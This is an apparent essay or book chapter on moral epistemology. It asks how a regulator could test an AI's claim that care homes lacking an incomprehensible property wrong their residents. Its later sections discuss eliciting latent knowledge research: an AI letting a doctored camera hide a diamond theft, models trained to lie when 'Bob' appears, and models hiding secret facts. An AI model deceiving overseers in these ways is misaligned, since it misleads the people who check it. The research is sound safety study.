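Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in the 1980s with a test of whether a fact is relevant to an explanation. The test, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *24.231 Ethics*, is that if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. So to find out whether the wrongness of burning the cat helps explain the passer-by's thought, we should ask what the passer-by would have thought if the act had not been wrong.

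Sturgeon's preferred answer relies on *supervenience*, the idea that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If the children's act had not been wrong, they would have been doing something other than torturing a cat for no reason, and the passer-by probably wouldn't have condemned it. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have had the racist, paranoid and self-aggrandising character that led him to order the murder of the Jews. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, enslaved people would have suffered less and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. In all three cases, changing the moral fact changes something that people can observe.

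Whether an act's wrongness helps explain an observer's judgement depends on the observer. A passer-by who hates children and assumes they are always misbehaving would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of their act would not help explain the judgement. Whether someone's moral judgements respond to moral facts is therefore an empirical question, and Sturgeon thinks that they generally do.

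Harman may instead have been asking whether the passer-by would still have thought the children's act was wrong if they had done exactly what they did and it had somehow not been wrong. The passer-by would have, so on this reading the wrongness looks irrelevant. But Sturgeon points out that the same reasoning would make the proton irrelevant. If the trail had appeared exactly as it did, and trails of that kind did not indicate protons, the physicist would still have thought, "There goes a proton." The physicist can avoid this result only by relying on physics, and Sturgeon sees no reason why moral observers shouldn't rely on some of their moral beliefs. One such belief is that nobody orders the murder of millions without being depraved. Combined with that belief, the claim that Hitler was a decent man has a false observable consequence, that he gave no such order.

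A common objection is that the natural facts alone explain what happened. Hitler's hatred and paranoia explain his orders, and calling him depraved adds a moral judgment but no further cause. A defender of Sturgeon can reply that Hitler's depravity consisted in his hatred and paranoia, so an explanation that cites them already cites his depravity.

That reply works only for people who already agree about which traits make someone depraved. An admirer of Hitler who called the same traits greatness would have predicted the same orders.

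Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, thinks that a sharper version of Harman's challenge survives Sturgeon's reply. Viggiano accepts that every test needs background beliefs, but argues that moral ones are usually of a different kind from those in physics. Physicists rely on beliefs about what protons cause, such as trails, whereas moral beliefs are usually about what makes an act wrong, such as the fact that it involves burning a cat. The wrongness doesn't cause the burning, so a passer-by who goes from "they are torturing a cat" to "that's wrong" is applying a moral principle, not testing one. Viggiano allows that Hitler is an exception, because people infer his depravity from the deeds it led to, much as a physicist infers a proton from its trail.

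Nobody can judge K directly. The regulator can judge it only by its effects, so it needs a case like Hitler's rather than one like the cat's.

Sturgeon's test also fails for K. The regulator would have to ask whether the AI would still have condemned the not-K homes if they had not been wronging anyone. In the cat example, people know to imagine the act without the cruelty, because they know the cruelty makes it wrong. For the homes, the AI would tell them to imagine K homes instead, which assumes that it is right about K. If it is mistaken, the not-K homes could be wronging nobody as they are now.

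### Discontent as a sign of injustice

Harman grants that his first premise is too strong as stated. Facts about the average American never explain what anyone sees a particular American do, yet people can still gather evidence about the average. If wrongness consisted of ordinary facts, as an average does, evidence about those facts could be evidence of wrongness.

Peter Railton developed an account of this kind in *Moral Realism* (1986), starting with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, drinks the milk he craves and feels worse. He then happens to buy a few bottles of 7-Up and feels better by the next morning. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. His interests have shaped his wants through experience, even though he may never understand why clear drinks help him.

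Railton thinks something similar can happen to a society. He defines the morally right course, roughly, as the one people would rationally approve if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that discounts one group's interests departs from this standard and so has a potential for unrest. Even if everyone in it believes it is just, the neglect may show up as alienation, low morale or declining respect for authority. These signs can appear before anyone thinks the arrangement is unjust, and can help explain why people later do. Railton's historical examples include revolts against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

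This model is attractive to the regulator because people become discontented before they understand why. Residents of not-K homes might grow listless or stop trusting the staff without anyone having a word for what was wrong. People can also support the link between neglect and discontent from history and their own experience, without relying on the AI.

But Sinclair (2006) argues in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* that wrongness causes nothing in Railton's account. People become restless because their interests go unmet. Even if every wrong arrangement left somebody's interests unmet, that wouldn't make the wrongness a cause. Similarly, every coloured object has mass, but its colour doesn't help explain why gravity pulls on it.

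Railton could reply that wrongness just is discounting people's interests. Sinclair answers that "discounting" is ambiguous. If it means leaving interests unmet, it isn't the same as wrongness, because a government that can't satisfy everyone may still do nothing wrong. If it means failing to count interests equally, it need not cause unrest. Sinclair imagines a rich society whose lawmakers consider only high earners, but whose laws happen to satisfy everyone's interests. If it means both at once, the unmet interests alone still explain the unrest, because people whose interests go unmet are no calmer when the authorities have considered those interests.

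Railton answers part of this. Chemists explain reactions by *valence*, an atom's capacity to combine with others, and those explanations kept their value after physicists showed what valence consists in. So a lower-level explanation doesn't by itself show that the higher-level one explains nothing. This answer is good but limited, because valence was justified by the large body of successful chemistry it organised, whereas Railton describes his own social history as sketchy and one-sided.

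He also concedes that evidence at this level can't distinguish his moral theory from close rivals. *Normative Explanations* (2007), a blog post, raises the related worry that, given how selfish people are, an egalitarian standard would probably predict social stability better than Railton's, which adds up everybody's interests. The post adds that this would be no reason to accept egalitarianism as a moral theory, because a standard can predict unrest well without being the right standard of justice.

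A care home could closely resemble Sinclair's rich society. Suppose its manager thinks only of the relatives who pay the fees, but they happen to want exactly what is good for the residents. Many people would say that this manager wrongs the residents, though no one fares worse. There would be no discontent to reveal the wrong. The AI's claim about homes where nobody fares worse is of the same type, but it lacks the description of the manager that lets people judge this one.

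### Evidence without explanation

Sarah McGrath (2021) rejects Harman's first premise, arguing in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation* that evidence for a claim need not be something the claim explains. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence that a storm is coming, but tomorrow's storm doesn't explain today's reading. On McGrath's view, even people who believe moral facts cause nothing can accept that observations support moral claims.

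Her book *Moral Knowledge* (2019) had already given an example, which Phillips (2020) outlines in a review. You believe that behaviour B is seriously wrong. You also believe that a certain person is morally upright and would not regularly do anything seriously wrong. Then you discover that this person regularly does B. Depending on the details, you might reasonably become less sure that B is wrong.

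Some invented figures show how this works. Say you are 80 per cent sure that B is wrong. You think an upright person has a 5 per cent chance of regularly doing B if it is wrong, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is wrong, given what you have discovered, is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.33

A purely factual discovery has cut your confidence in your moral belief from 0.80 to 0.33. But that calculation assumes the person is upright. If you were only 70 per cent sure of that, and you think someone who isn't upright has a 40 per cent chance of doing B whether or not your moral belief is true, your confidence in the belief falls only to 0.61. Your confidence that the person is upright also falls, from 0.70 to 0.41. The same discovery can count against your moral belief or your opinion of the person, and your other beliefs determine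 how much it counts against each.

Wilkinson (2021), in another review of *Moral Knowledge*, accepts that such discoveries should change people's minds but denies that they are a new kind of evidence. In one of McGrath's examples, Ted thinks same-sex relationships are wrong and then learns that Fred, a colleague he considers a good person, is in one. Wilkinson argues that Fred's conduct shows Ted what Fred thinks, so Ted is relying on Fred's moral judgement, as he would if Fred had told him. People can pass on anything by testimony, including truths of logic that nobody could establish by observation. On this reading, Ted has observed Fred's opinion, which Fred must have formed on some other basis.

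Phillips is more sympathetic, but notes that the discovery bears on B only through an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an extra assumption that connects the two. Here the assumption is that the person is upright and wouldn't regularly do serious wrong. McGrath calls the support "direct" because it doesn't come from establishing some non-moral fact that makes B acceptable. Phillips finds the label reasonable but potentially misleading, since there would be no support without the auxiliary hypothesis.

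Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, adds that the people in McGrath's examples already have some moral knowledge. Ted can learn from Fred only because Ted already knows a good deal about what decent people are like. Kornblith asks where such knowledge originally comes from, and considers the possibility that people have a natural capacity to recognise unfairness. When someone serving a pie takes a huge slice and gives everybody else a small one, the others see at once that this isn't fair. Whether people have this capacity by nature or acquire it as they grow up, it doesn't help them judge K, because nobody looks at a not-K home and reacts as the diners do.

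McGrath's approach suggests a test the regulator could try. Suppose the AI predicts that the nurses whose colleagues rate them most conscientious will leave not-K homes sooner than K homes, while less conscientious nurses will stay equally long in both. Nobody tells the nurses which homes are which, and pay and hours are the same. If the prediction came true, the regulator would have some reason to suspect that something in not-K homes troubles people's consciences. The bridge principle would be that conscientious people tend to be uneasy around wrongdoing, a claim people can support from experience. The test could even bear on final importance, because a conscientious nurse objects to secretly reading letters even when it harms nobody.

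The evidence would still be modest. Conscientious nurses may tire sooner or be more bothered by disorganization, and a home can be disorganized without wronging anyone. These nurses would also have to be reacting to something they couldn't identify, whereas a nurse who objects to letters being read knows that someone is reading them. If the nurses reliably reacted to K, it would be less hidden than everyone supposed, and the regulator should ask them what they noticed before asking the AI for more forecasts.

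### Who supplies the bridge principle?

Sturgeon relies on the belief that only a depraved person would order the murder of millions, Railton on the belief that neglected people tend to grow discontented, and McGrath on the belief that upright people rarely do serious wrong. People held all three beliefs before anyone proposed a test, because they have long experience of cruelty, neglect and decency. They can also argue about these beliefs, find exceptions and revise them.

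To do the same for K, the regulator would need a premise of the form "homes that wrong people in this way will show X". People could support that premise if they had encountered the same wrong elsewhere and seen what followed, or if they understood the wrong well enough to predict its effects, but neither is possible with K.

The AI could supply the premise itself. It might say that people wronged in this way hang their coats on the left-hand peg, then correctly predict that residents of not-K homes will do so. The inspectors would learn that whether a home is K is related to which peg its residents use, but they would have only the AI's word that using the left-hand peg is a sign of being wronged. An AI that considered K morally trivial could make the same prediction and say that using the left-hand peg is typical of trivial differences.

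Anyone can give any moral claim an observable consequence by adding a premise that connects the two. Take the claim that homes with odd street numbers wrong their residents, and add the premise that if they do, it will rain on Tuesday. Together these predict rain on Tuesday, but rain would be no evidence for the moral claim, because nobody has any reason to accept the added premise. *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism* (Yasenchuk, 1995) argues more broadly that combining moral principles with extra assumptions, in the way Duhem described for physics, never tests those principles empirically. The regulator only has to insist on independent support for the premise that connects the wrong to the observation, and can do so without accepting this broader argument.

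The difficulty also appears when the inference is reversed. By the laws of probability, if finding depression makes it more likely that a home wrongs its residents, then learning that a home wrongs its residents must make depression more likely. But some philosophers are suspicious of reasoning from moral premises to facts. Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, imagine a student who believes that doing what is best overall is never wrong and that killing an innocent child is always wrong. The student concludes that killing an innocent child is never best overall. The logic is valid, but the student has discovered nothing about the world and ought to reconsider one of the premises. *Ethical Evidence* takes the opposite view, that moral claims can legitimately serve as evidence about facts.

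The regulator can allow some of these inferences without settling the dispute. If it learns that a home humiliates its residents, it can reasonably expect to find unhappy people, because it knows what humiliation does. It has much less idea what to expect if it learns only that a home wrongs its residents in some way that no one can describe. For the same reason, what the inspectors find is weaker evidence of such a wrong than of humiliation.

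The AI may still be useful because it could propose a sign that people have never thought of, which they could then check against wrongs they already recognise. The principle would then rest on human judgement, even though an AI had suggested it. The regulator could use such a sign for K only if K resembled the familiar wrongs closely enough.

### Do serious wrongs leave traces?

A broad principle might cover K even if nobody understands K. One plausible candidate, which people can test, is that serious wrongs tend to leave traces in people's lives. Researchers could look at homes where investigators later established that staff had humiliated, robbed or needlessly sedated residents, and at homes that differed only in innocent ways, such as having dark corridors or a bad cook. They could then compare how often a given trace appears in each group.

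How much a trace would tell the regulator depends on both frequencies. Suppose the regulator is already sure that K is real and gives it a 0.3 chance of mattering in itself. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that "mattering" here means that not-K homes wrong their residents. With invented frequencies, Bayes' rule gives:

| Trace in not-K homes | Chance of it if K marks a wrong | Chance of it if K is innocent | M if inspectors find it | M if they don't |
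|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Residents stop asking staff for help | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| The same, if K is unlike familiar wrongs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| The same, if wrongs like K leave no special trace | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Low mood is weak evidence for M, since dark corridors cause it too. A more specific trace, such as residents being afraid to ring for a nurse, could be much stronger evidence, because dark corridors are unlikely to cause it. If that fear were common where staff wrong residents and rare elsewhere, finding it would raise the probability of M from 0.30 to 0.84, far above the earlier ceiling. So a general principle can in theory fill the gap between observations and a moral claim, and the regulator should prefer forecasts of specific traces to forecasts of depression.

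But the 0.84 assumes that K behaves like the wrongs the researchers studied. They could study only wrongs that somebody had noticed, and people notice wrongs partly because of the traces they leave. The 0.60 is therefore probably too high for wrongs in general, and it may be far too high for one that experienced inspectors have missed for years. If the right figure is 0.10, the same finding raises the probability of M only to 0.46.

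Traces are also faintest in people who can't easily react. Railton says neglected people may show no discontent because they have learned to expect little, or because they are scattered, weak or afraid. He mentions children and future generations as groups that can't organise on their own behalf, and notes that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. Many care-home residents are frail, isolated and dependent on the staff, and some have dementia. If the regulator treated the absence of a trace as evidence that all was well, it would be most likely to miss wrongs against the residents least able to show them.

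Treating people fairly can cause discontent too. If a home stops giving the best rooms to whoever complains loudest, the people who lose their rooms will be angry and may stop trusting the staff. Inspectors who looked only for anger and mistrust could mistake the reform for a wrong. Researchers can reduce this error by including such reforms among their innocent differences, but only the kinds that people already recognise as fair.

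The principle helps least with the AI's claim about homes where nobody fares worse. Secretly reading a resident's letters leaves no trace as long as it stays secret, but sometimes the resident finds out, and their anger alerts other people to something they might condemn too. The resident is angry because they understand what the care worker did. No resident of a not-K home can find out about K in this way, so even if the AI is right, the inspectors will never meet someone who has discovered the wrong and resents it.

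## Checking the AI's verdicts on cases humans can judge

Forecasts about care homes can raise M no higher than the probability that a real K would matter, which the regulator put at 0.3. The AI's moral verdicts on other cases might raise that probability. Suppose the AI says that the principle it uses to condemn not-K homes applies everywhere, and uses it to judge 1,000 situations that people understand, such as a nurse hitting a resident or a manager spending a dead resident's savings before the family learns of the death. If people reach the same verdicts, the regulator may feel entitled to give more weight to what the AI says about K.

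### Fitting principles to judgements

Philosophers often test principles this way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the goal *reflective equilibrium*. People start with their *considered judgements*, those made calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would yield them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they change or drop whichever seems less secure, and they continue until their principles and judgements fit together. For example, someone who thinks lying is always wrong may decide that the principle needs an exception for lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. People may instead drop a judgement, for example when they notice that they judge a thief more harshly for having a foreign accent.

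The regulator can do only part of this, because it can compare verdicts but can't amend a principle that nobody can understand. It must also rely on the AI's claim that one principle produced both the 1,000 verdicts and the verdict on K. The AI could condemn hitting residents because it learned from human writing that this is wrong, and condemn not-K homes for some unrelated reason. Researchers might look for the part of the AI's internal workings that produces the K label, switch it off, and see whether the verdicts on familiar cases change. If they don't, those verdicts may still be evidence about the AI's moral judgement in general, but not about the principle behind K.

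Harman objected that such tests compare a principle only with our "moral sensibility", not with the world. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*, replies that Harman's rule about evidence and explanation defeats itself. The rule doesn't help to explain anyone's judgements, so by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it. If Pust is right, considered judgements may be evidence about right and wrong. Even so, the 1,000 cases directly measure only how well the AI's verdicts match people's.

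### From agreement to trust

The regulator's reasoning would go like this:

1. The AI agrees with people on the cases that people can judge.
2. Nothing suggests that it does worse on the cases that they can't judge.
3. So people should trust it on those cases too, including K.

People reason this way about instruments. If a mercury thermometer matches a reliable one at every temperature from 0 to 40 degrees, they will trust it at 60, and they can, because they know how mercury behaves there. They would be wrong to trust it at −45, because mercury freezes at about −39, and comparisons between 0 and 40 degrees would not reveal this. Nobody knows how the AI arrives at its verdict on K, so the second premise may only mean that nobody has been able to examine how it does so.

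*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how an AI could agree with people on every case they can check and still mislead them on the rest. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after various sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it. An AI that correctly predicts the doctored video must in some sense have registered the tampering. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is how to train the AI to report such things when people ask.

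The obvious method is to train the AI on questions people can answer confidently, such as whether the diamond is still there after a clumsy theft in full view, and hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly. But this training could produce either of two systems. A *direct translator* reports in human terms what the AI has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. As long as the people supplying the training answers are right, both systems give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only in cases where the video is misleading, and the diamond's owner needs the truth in those cases.

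In ethics, the contrast is between an AI that reports what is wrong and one that reports what people would call wrong. A strict human simulator would not distinguish K homes from not-K homes, because people see no difference between them. The AI's verdict on K therefore shows that it isn't a strict simulator. But it could be a *mimic*, which copies human verdicts where they exist and does something else where they don't. For example, it might condemn any home whose recordings resemble those of homes that people have condemned, even if only the hum of the boilers is similar.

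Christiano and colleagues chose questions that are not "philosophically fraught". Everybody knows what it means for a diamond to be missing, and a person standing in the vault could have seen that it was gone. In their example, the AI might record what is at every point in space, and the translator would only have to convert this record into "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The AI's finding about K has no such translation. The nearest human word is "wrong", and the regulator is trying to find out whether that word applies.

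### What agreement is worth

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the AI tracks moral truth, a 0.3 chance that it is a mimic, and a 0.5 chance that it is a poor judge who would match people 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that people are right about all the test cases. A poor judge has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of matching them 50 times in a row, so 50 matches practically rule out a poor judge. The chance that the AI tracks moral truth rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. The other 950 cases add almost nothing, because a tracker and a mimic would both match people on them.

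This does raise the ceiling on M. Say a tracker would be right about K, and that otherwise a real K has a 0.125 chance of mattering. Then P(M | D), the chance that K matters if it is real, changes as follows:

Before the test: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30

After the test: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.475

The regulator should welcome the increase, though no further agreement will take M above 0.475.

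Perfect agreement with human verdicts can even count against the AI. If people are wrong about 5 per cent of the cases, a tracker has only a 0.6 per cent chance of matching them 100 times in a row, whereas a mimic will copy their mistakes. A hundred matches would then lower the probability that the AI is a tracker from 0.2 to about 0.004. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about training, where even one human mistake favours the system that copies it.

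### Work on the problem since 2021

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe some of the proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and how each could fail. One was to reward a system for giving more varied answers, because a human simulator, which answers as a person would, would say "yes, the diamond is there" whenever the video looked normal. But a simulator could get the reward by choosing at random among the situations a person would think possible.

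Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that the difficulty is general. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict which code the engineer would *call* correct rather than which code is correct. These predictions differ when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. By their first theorem, if training rewards only behaviour, and the evaluator would go wrong on some case outside the training set, the resulting system is not guaranteed to be honest. By their second, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator.

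The first theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong system, and it doesn't cover methods for examining the AI's internals. It also assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer when a question concerns something missing from the AI's picture of the world. With K, the variable is missing from the human picture instead.

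Methods that look inside a model have had some success in experiments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer untruthfully whenever "Bob" appeared in the question. The researchers trained *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, on easy questions that the model answered truthfully. The probes then recovered much of the truth about hard questions that the model answered falsely because they included "Bob". *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) presents a public set of models that hide a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, so that others can test methods for extracting it.

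Other methods use no human answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It elicited the model's ability to tell a blogger's gender from their writing, which the model does much better than people. But when the researchers defined a "better" poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate the sun with quality. So this method finds whatever distinction already stands out to the model. If K stands out to the regulator's AI, the method might well return K as the label for homes that wrong their residents, even if K has nothing to do with wrongs.

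Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this kind of confusion is common. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked which public statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, they mixed maths solutions with political value claims, hoping for confident answers about the maths and middling scores for the values, but every method was about as confident about the values as about the maths.

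The models were from 2024, and the researchers admit that mixing maths with politics is artificial. Someone who thinks there are moral facts could also object that confidence about values isn't always a mistake. But the regulator can't treat a strong internal signal that not-K homes are wrong as evidence that the AI has discovered something, because these methods gave equally strong signals about ordinary party politics.

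*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on answers graded by evaluators of varying quality, then prompting it for answers an ideal evaluator would approve. This could work where people have examples of better and worse evaluation, but nobody has an example of a better evaluator recognizing the wrong in a not-K home.

Even a complete solution to ELK would not assure the regulator that the AI is right, because an honest AI reports what it believes, and it may be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable enough system will be right whenever it is honest, provided that it is in a position to work out the answer. This leaves the original question of whether any system is in that position about K. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, a reader asks a related question. If a small set of human answers to factual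 questions were enough for an AI to work out what people value in cases far beyond them, where would the extra information come from? Another reader suggests that it comes from assuming that there is a true boundary to find. For K, this means assuming that human verdicts on 1,000 familiar cases already determine whether not-K homes are wrong.

### When the AI disagrees

An AI that matched people on every case would teach them nothing about those cases, so the interesting verdicts are the ones that differ from people's. Such a verdict could be a discovery or a mistake, and the rate of agreement can't be used to tell which.

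Suppose the AI and a panel of people each judge every case "wrong" or "not wrong", and make their mistakes independently. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the panel 95 per cent, they will agree on 94.1 per cent of cases, and the AI will be right in 84 per cent of their disagreements. If their accuracies are swapped, they will still agree on 94.1 per cent of cases, but the AI will be right in only 16 per cent of their disagreements. A regulator who knows only that they disagreed on 59 of 1,000 cases therefore can't tell whether to mostly defer to the AI or mostly ignore it.

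If the regulator scores every disagreement with human judgement as an error, it will favour AIs that mimic people. But to give an AI credit for disagreeing, it needs grounds other than agreement, or it will reward any AI that says strange things with confidence. Those grounds might be reasons that people can recognise as good, since reflective equilibrium lets people give up a judgement when they see a good reason to.

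Suppose the AI condemns a care home that everyone admires for its kindness, where staff button the residents' shirts, pour their tea and cut up their food. The inspectors are baffled. The AI then points out that most of these residents could do such things themselves, slowly, and that the staff have taken away the last parts of the day the residents could manage for themselves. Many inspectors might then agree with the verdict and be able to explain why. They could also check the facts by letting residents pour their own tea for a month. This is the best result the regulator could hope for from a test of moral verdicts, because people have accepted a verdict they didn't share at first, for a reason they can assess without trusting the AI.

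Even here, the regulator has to make sure that the inspectors accepted the reason because it was good, not because the AI was persuasive. A mimic could also produce such verdicts if it had learned to predict what people would accept after reflection, as good novelists and campaigners often can. Such a mimic would still be useful on any question people can reflect on, but it wouldn't help with K, because people can't reflect on a difference they can't grasp.

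### Bentham's surprising verdicts

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham did something like this on two subjects. One was sex between men, which England punished with death in his day. In an essay of about 1785, he went through the harms that people blamed on it, such as weakening men, reducing the population and leading husbands to neglect their wives. He found that none of them justified the punishment, and thought that the laws rested largely on disgust. He didn't dare publish the essay, which first appeared in full in 1978. By then, England had abolished the death penalty for such acts in 1861, and England and Wales had stopped treating private sex between two men over 21 as a crime in 1967.

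The other subject was animals. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham wrote that the question about them is not whether they can reason or talk, but "Can they suffer?" Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two centuries later the reviewers were still trying to determine whether crabs and octopuses can suffer.

Both verdicts came from one principle, that acts are right or wrong according to the pleasure and pain they cause. A panel of respectable Englishmen in 1785 would have judged both verdicts wrong, and someone mimicking the opinion of the day would not have reached them. People who agree with Bentham now can also check his reasons themselves, and some of these are factual. For example, the population did not collapse after 1967. So their agreement is better evidence for the principle than agreement that murder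 is wrong would be.

But these are the verdicts Bentham's admirers remember him for. He also spent years promoting the *panopticon*, a circular building in which an unseen inspector could watch any inmate at any moment, and recommended it for poorhouses and hospitals as well as prisons. Few people today would want to live in one. Someone deciding how far to trust his surprising verdicts would have to list all of them and count the failures too.

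Bentham's reasons were also the main support for his verdict. A person can see that a private act between willing adults harms nobody without knowing who pointed it out. Bentham's success therefore does little to support a verdict that comes without a reason anyone can follow. It supports the AI's claim about final importance even less, because on Bentham's principle an act that makes no difference to anyone's pleasure or pain can't wrong anybody. If later agreement with Bentham is evidence for that principle, it is some evidence against the claim that not-K homes wrong residents who fare no worse.

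### Backtests on old text

Researchers could test whether an AI can repeat Bentham's feat by adapting the *backtest*, which in finance checks a trading strategy against past prices. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans, applies this idea to language models. A developer trains a model only on text written before a certain date, then asks it about what came later. Evans suggests testing whether a model trained on text up to 1989 could reinvent the web, or whether one trained on text up to 2019 could forecast the course of the pandemic. A moral backtest would test whether a model trained only on text up to 1780 could arrive at Bentham's verdicts.

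The nearest thing so far is by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and made two models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They put 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews to each model and summarised the answers as scores on 19 dimensions. An AI that learns from these stand-ins, one century after another, then faces three tasks:

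- In *PG-Follow*, it has to keep up with values as they change.
- In *PG-Predict*, it has to get close to the values of later centuries before it has seen them.
- In *PG-Coevolve*, it also influences the stand-ins, and gets a higher score if their values end up nearer to those of later centuries.

PG-Predict is the closest to a test of moral foresight. Qiu and colleagues compared AIs that simply learned the current century's values with AIs that projected recent changes forward. They did this with two standard ways of training on people's preferences, known as RLHF and DPO. The best scores from each approach, where higher is better, were:

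| Approach | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the current century's values | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Project one century ahead | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Project two centuries ahead | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Projecting ahead helped with RLHF, but an AI that did not look ahead scored highest overall. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say their stand-ins had only a limited ability to reflect historical changes in values. One likely reason is that every stand-in was a further-trained version of Llama 3, a modern model that had already been trained on text about the abolition of slavery. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that neither instructions nor extra training fully removes traces of the present from a modern model's writing.

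Developers have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. The largest is talkie, which learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. The *talkie 13b* page from talkie-lm also offers a second model with the same design and amount of training, but trained on modern text, so that researchers can see how the date of the text affects the model.

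*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used talkie in an experiment about morals, but tested people rather than the model. The 240 participants chatted with either talkie or a current model, then guessed whether that model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who chatted with talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral than they are now. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists forecasting events, making inventions and learning to program as the research aims for talkie. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a model can make a moral discovery.

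By default, models trained on old text tend to repeat the prejudices of their time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports how two Polish models trained on pre-1918 text continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question". One produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other invented population figures. The prompt invited this, and one of the models wrote a birth notice when given a neutral opening. A model that only continues old text is close to a human simulator for its period, so a moral backtest would have to ask it to criticise the period's practices and give reasons.

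If a model trained only on text up to 1780 did this and reached Bentham's two verdicts, with few foolish ones beside them, that would be impressive evidence that an AI can get beyond the opinions in its training text. Researchers would first have to check that it hadn't just picked up a minority view, since Quakers, for instance, were attacking slavery in print long before 1780. They would also need far more text than survives. Evans says that a strong model might need 50 trillion words, about 200 times what talkie had. He suggests that an AI trained only on the old text could write more like it.

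The answer key for the test would still be what people think today. Qiu and colleagues make no assumption about which changes count as progress, so a model scores higher on their benchmark the closer it comes to later values, whatever those are. If slavery returned in the next century, an AI that predicted it would score well. Researchers could instead score the model against the changes that people now regard as improvements, but that would rely on present-day considered judgements. The answer key also contains only things that people eventually came to understand, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model does with differences that people never understand.

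### The right verdict for the right reasons

The regulator might learn more from how the AI reaches its verdicts. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May distinguishes *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who copies the answers to an ethics exam performs well without being competent. May and co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Nature* that existing tests of AI measure only performance. They say evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale.

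One obstacle is that models have already been trained on the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the *facsimile problem*, because a model can imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Hendy, Guyot and colleagues review existing tests and likewise criticise their heavy reliance on ready-made moral scenarios. May and the co-authors therefore want questions that no model has been trained on, such as a case of artificial insemination that makes a father his own half-brother.

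They also want testers to change one detail at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system should change its verdict for the party but not for the day. Current models do fairly well on part of this. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that when researchers added morally irrelevant noise to cases, eight models listed a different number of moral considerations, but the meaning of those considerations stayed much the same. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but allows that future ones might be.

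Tests like these can expose an AI that has memorised its answers. They are less good at exposing one that imitates human judgement well, because people's verdicts also depend on the party and not on the day, so a good imitation would show the same pattern. The MINT Lab, a research group that works on the moral competence of AI, says it is easier to show that an AI is incompetent than to prove that it is competent.

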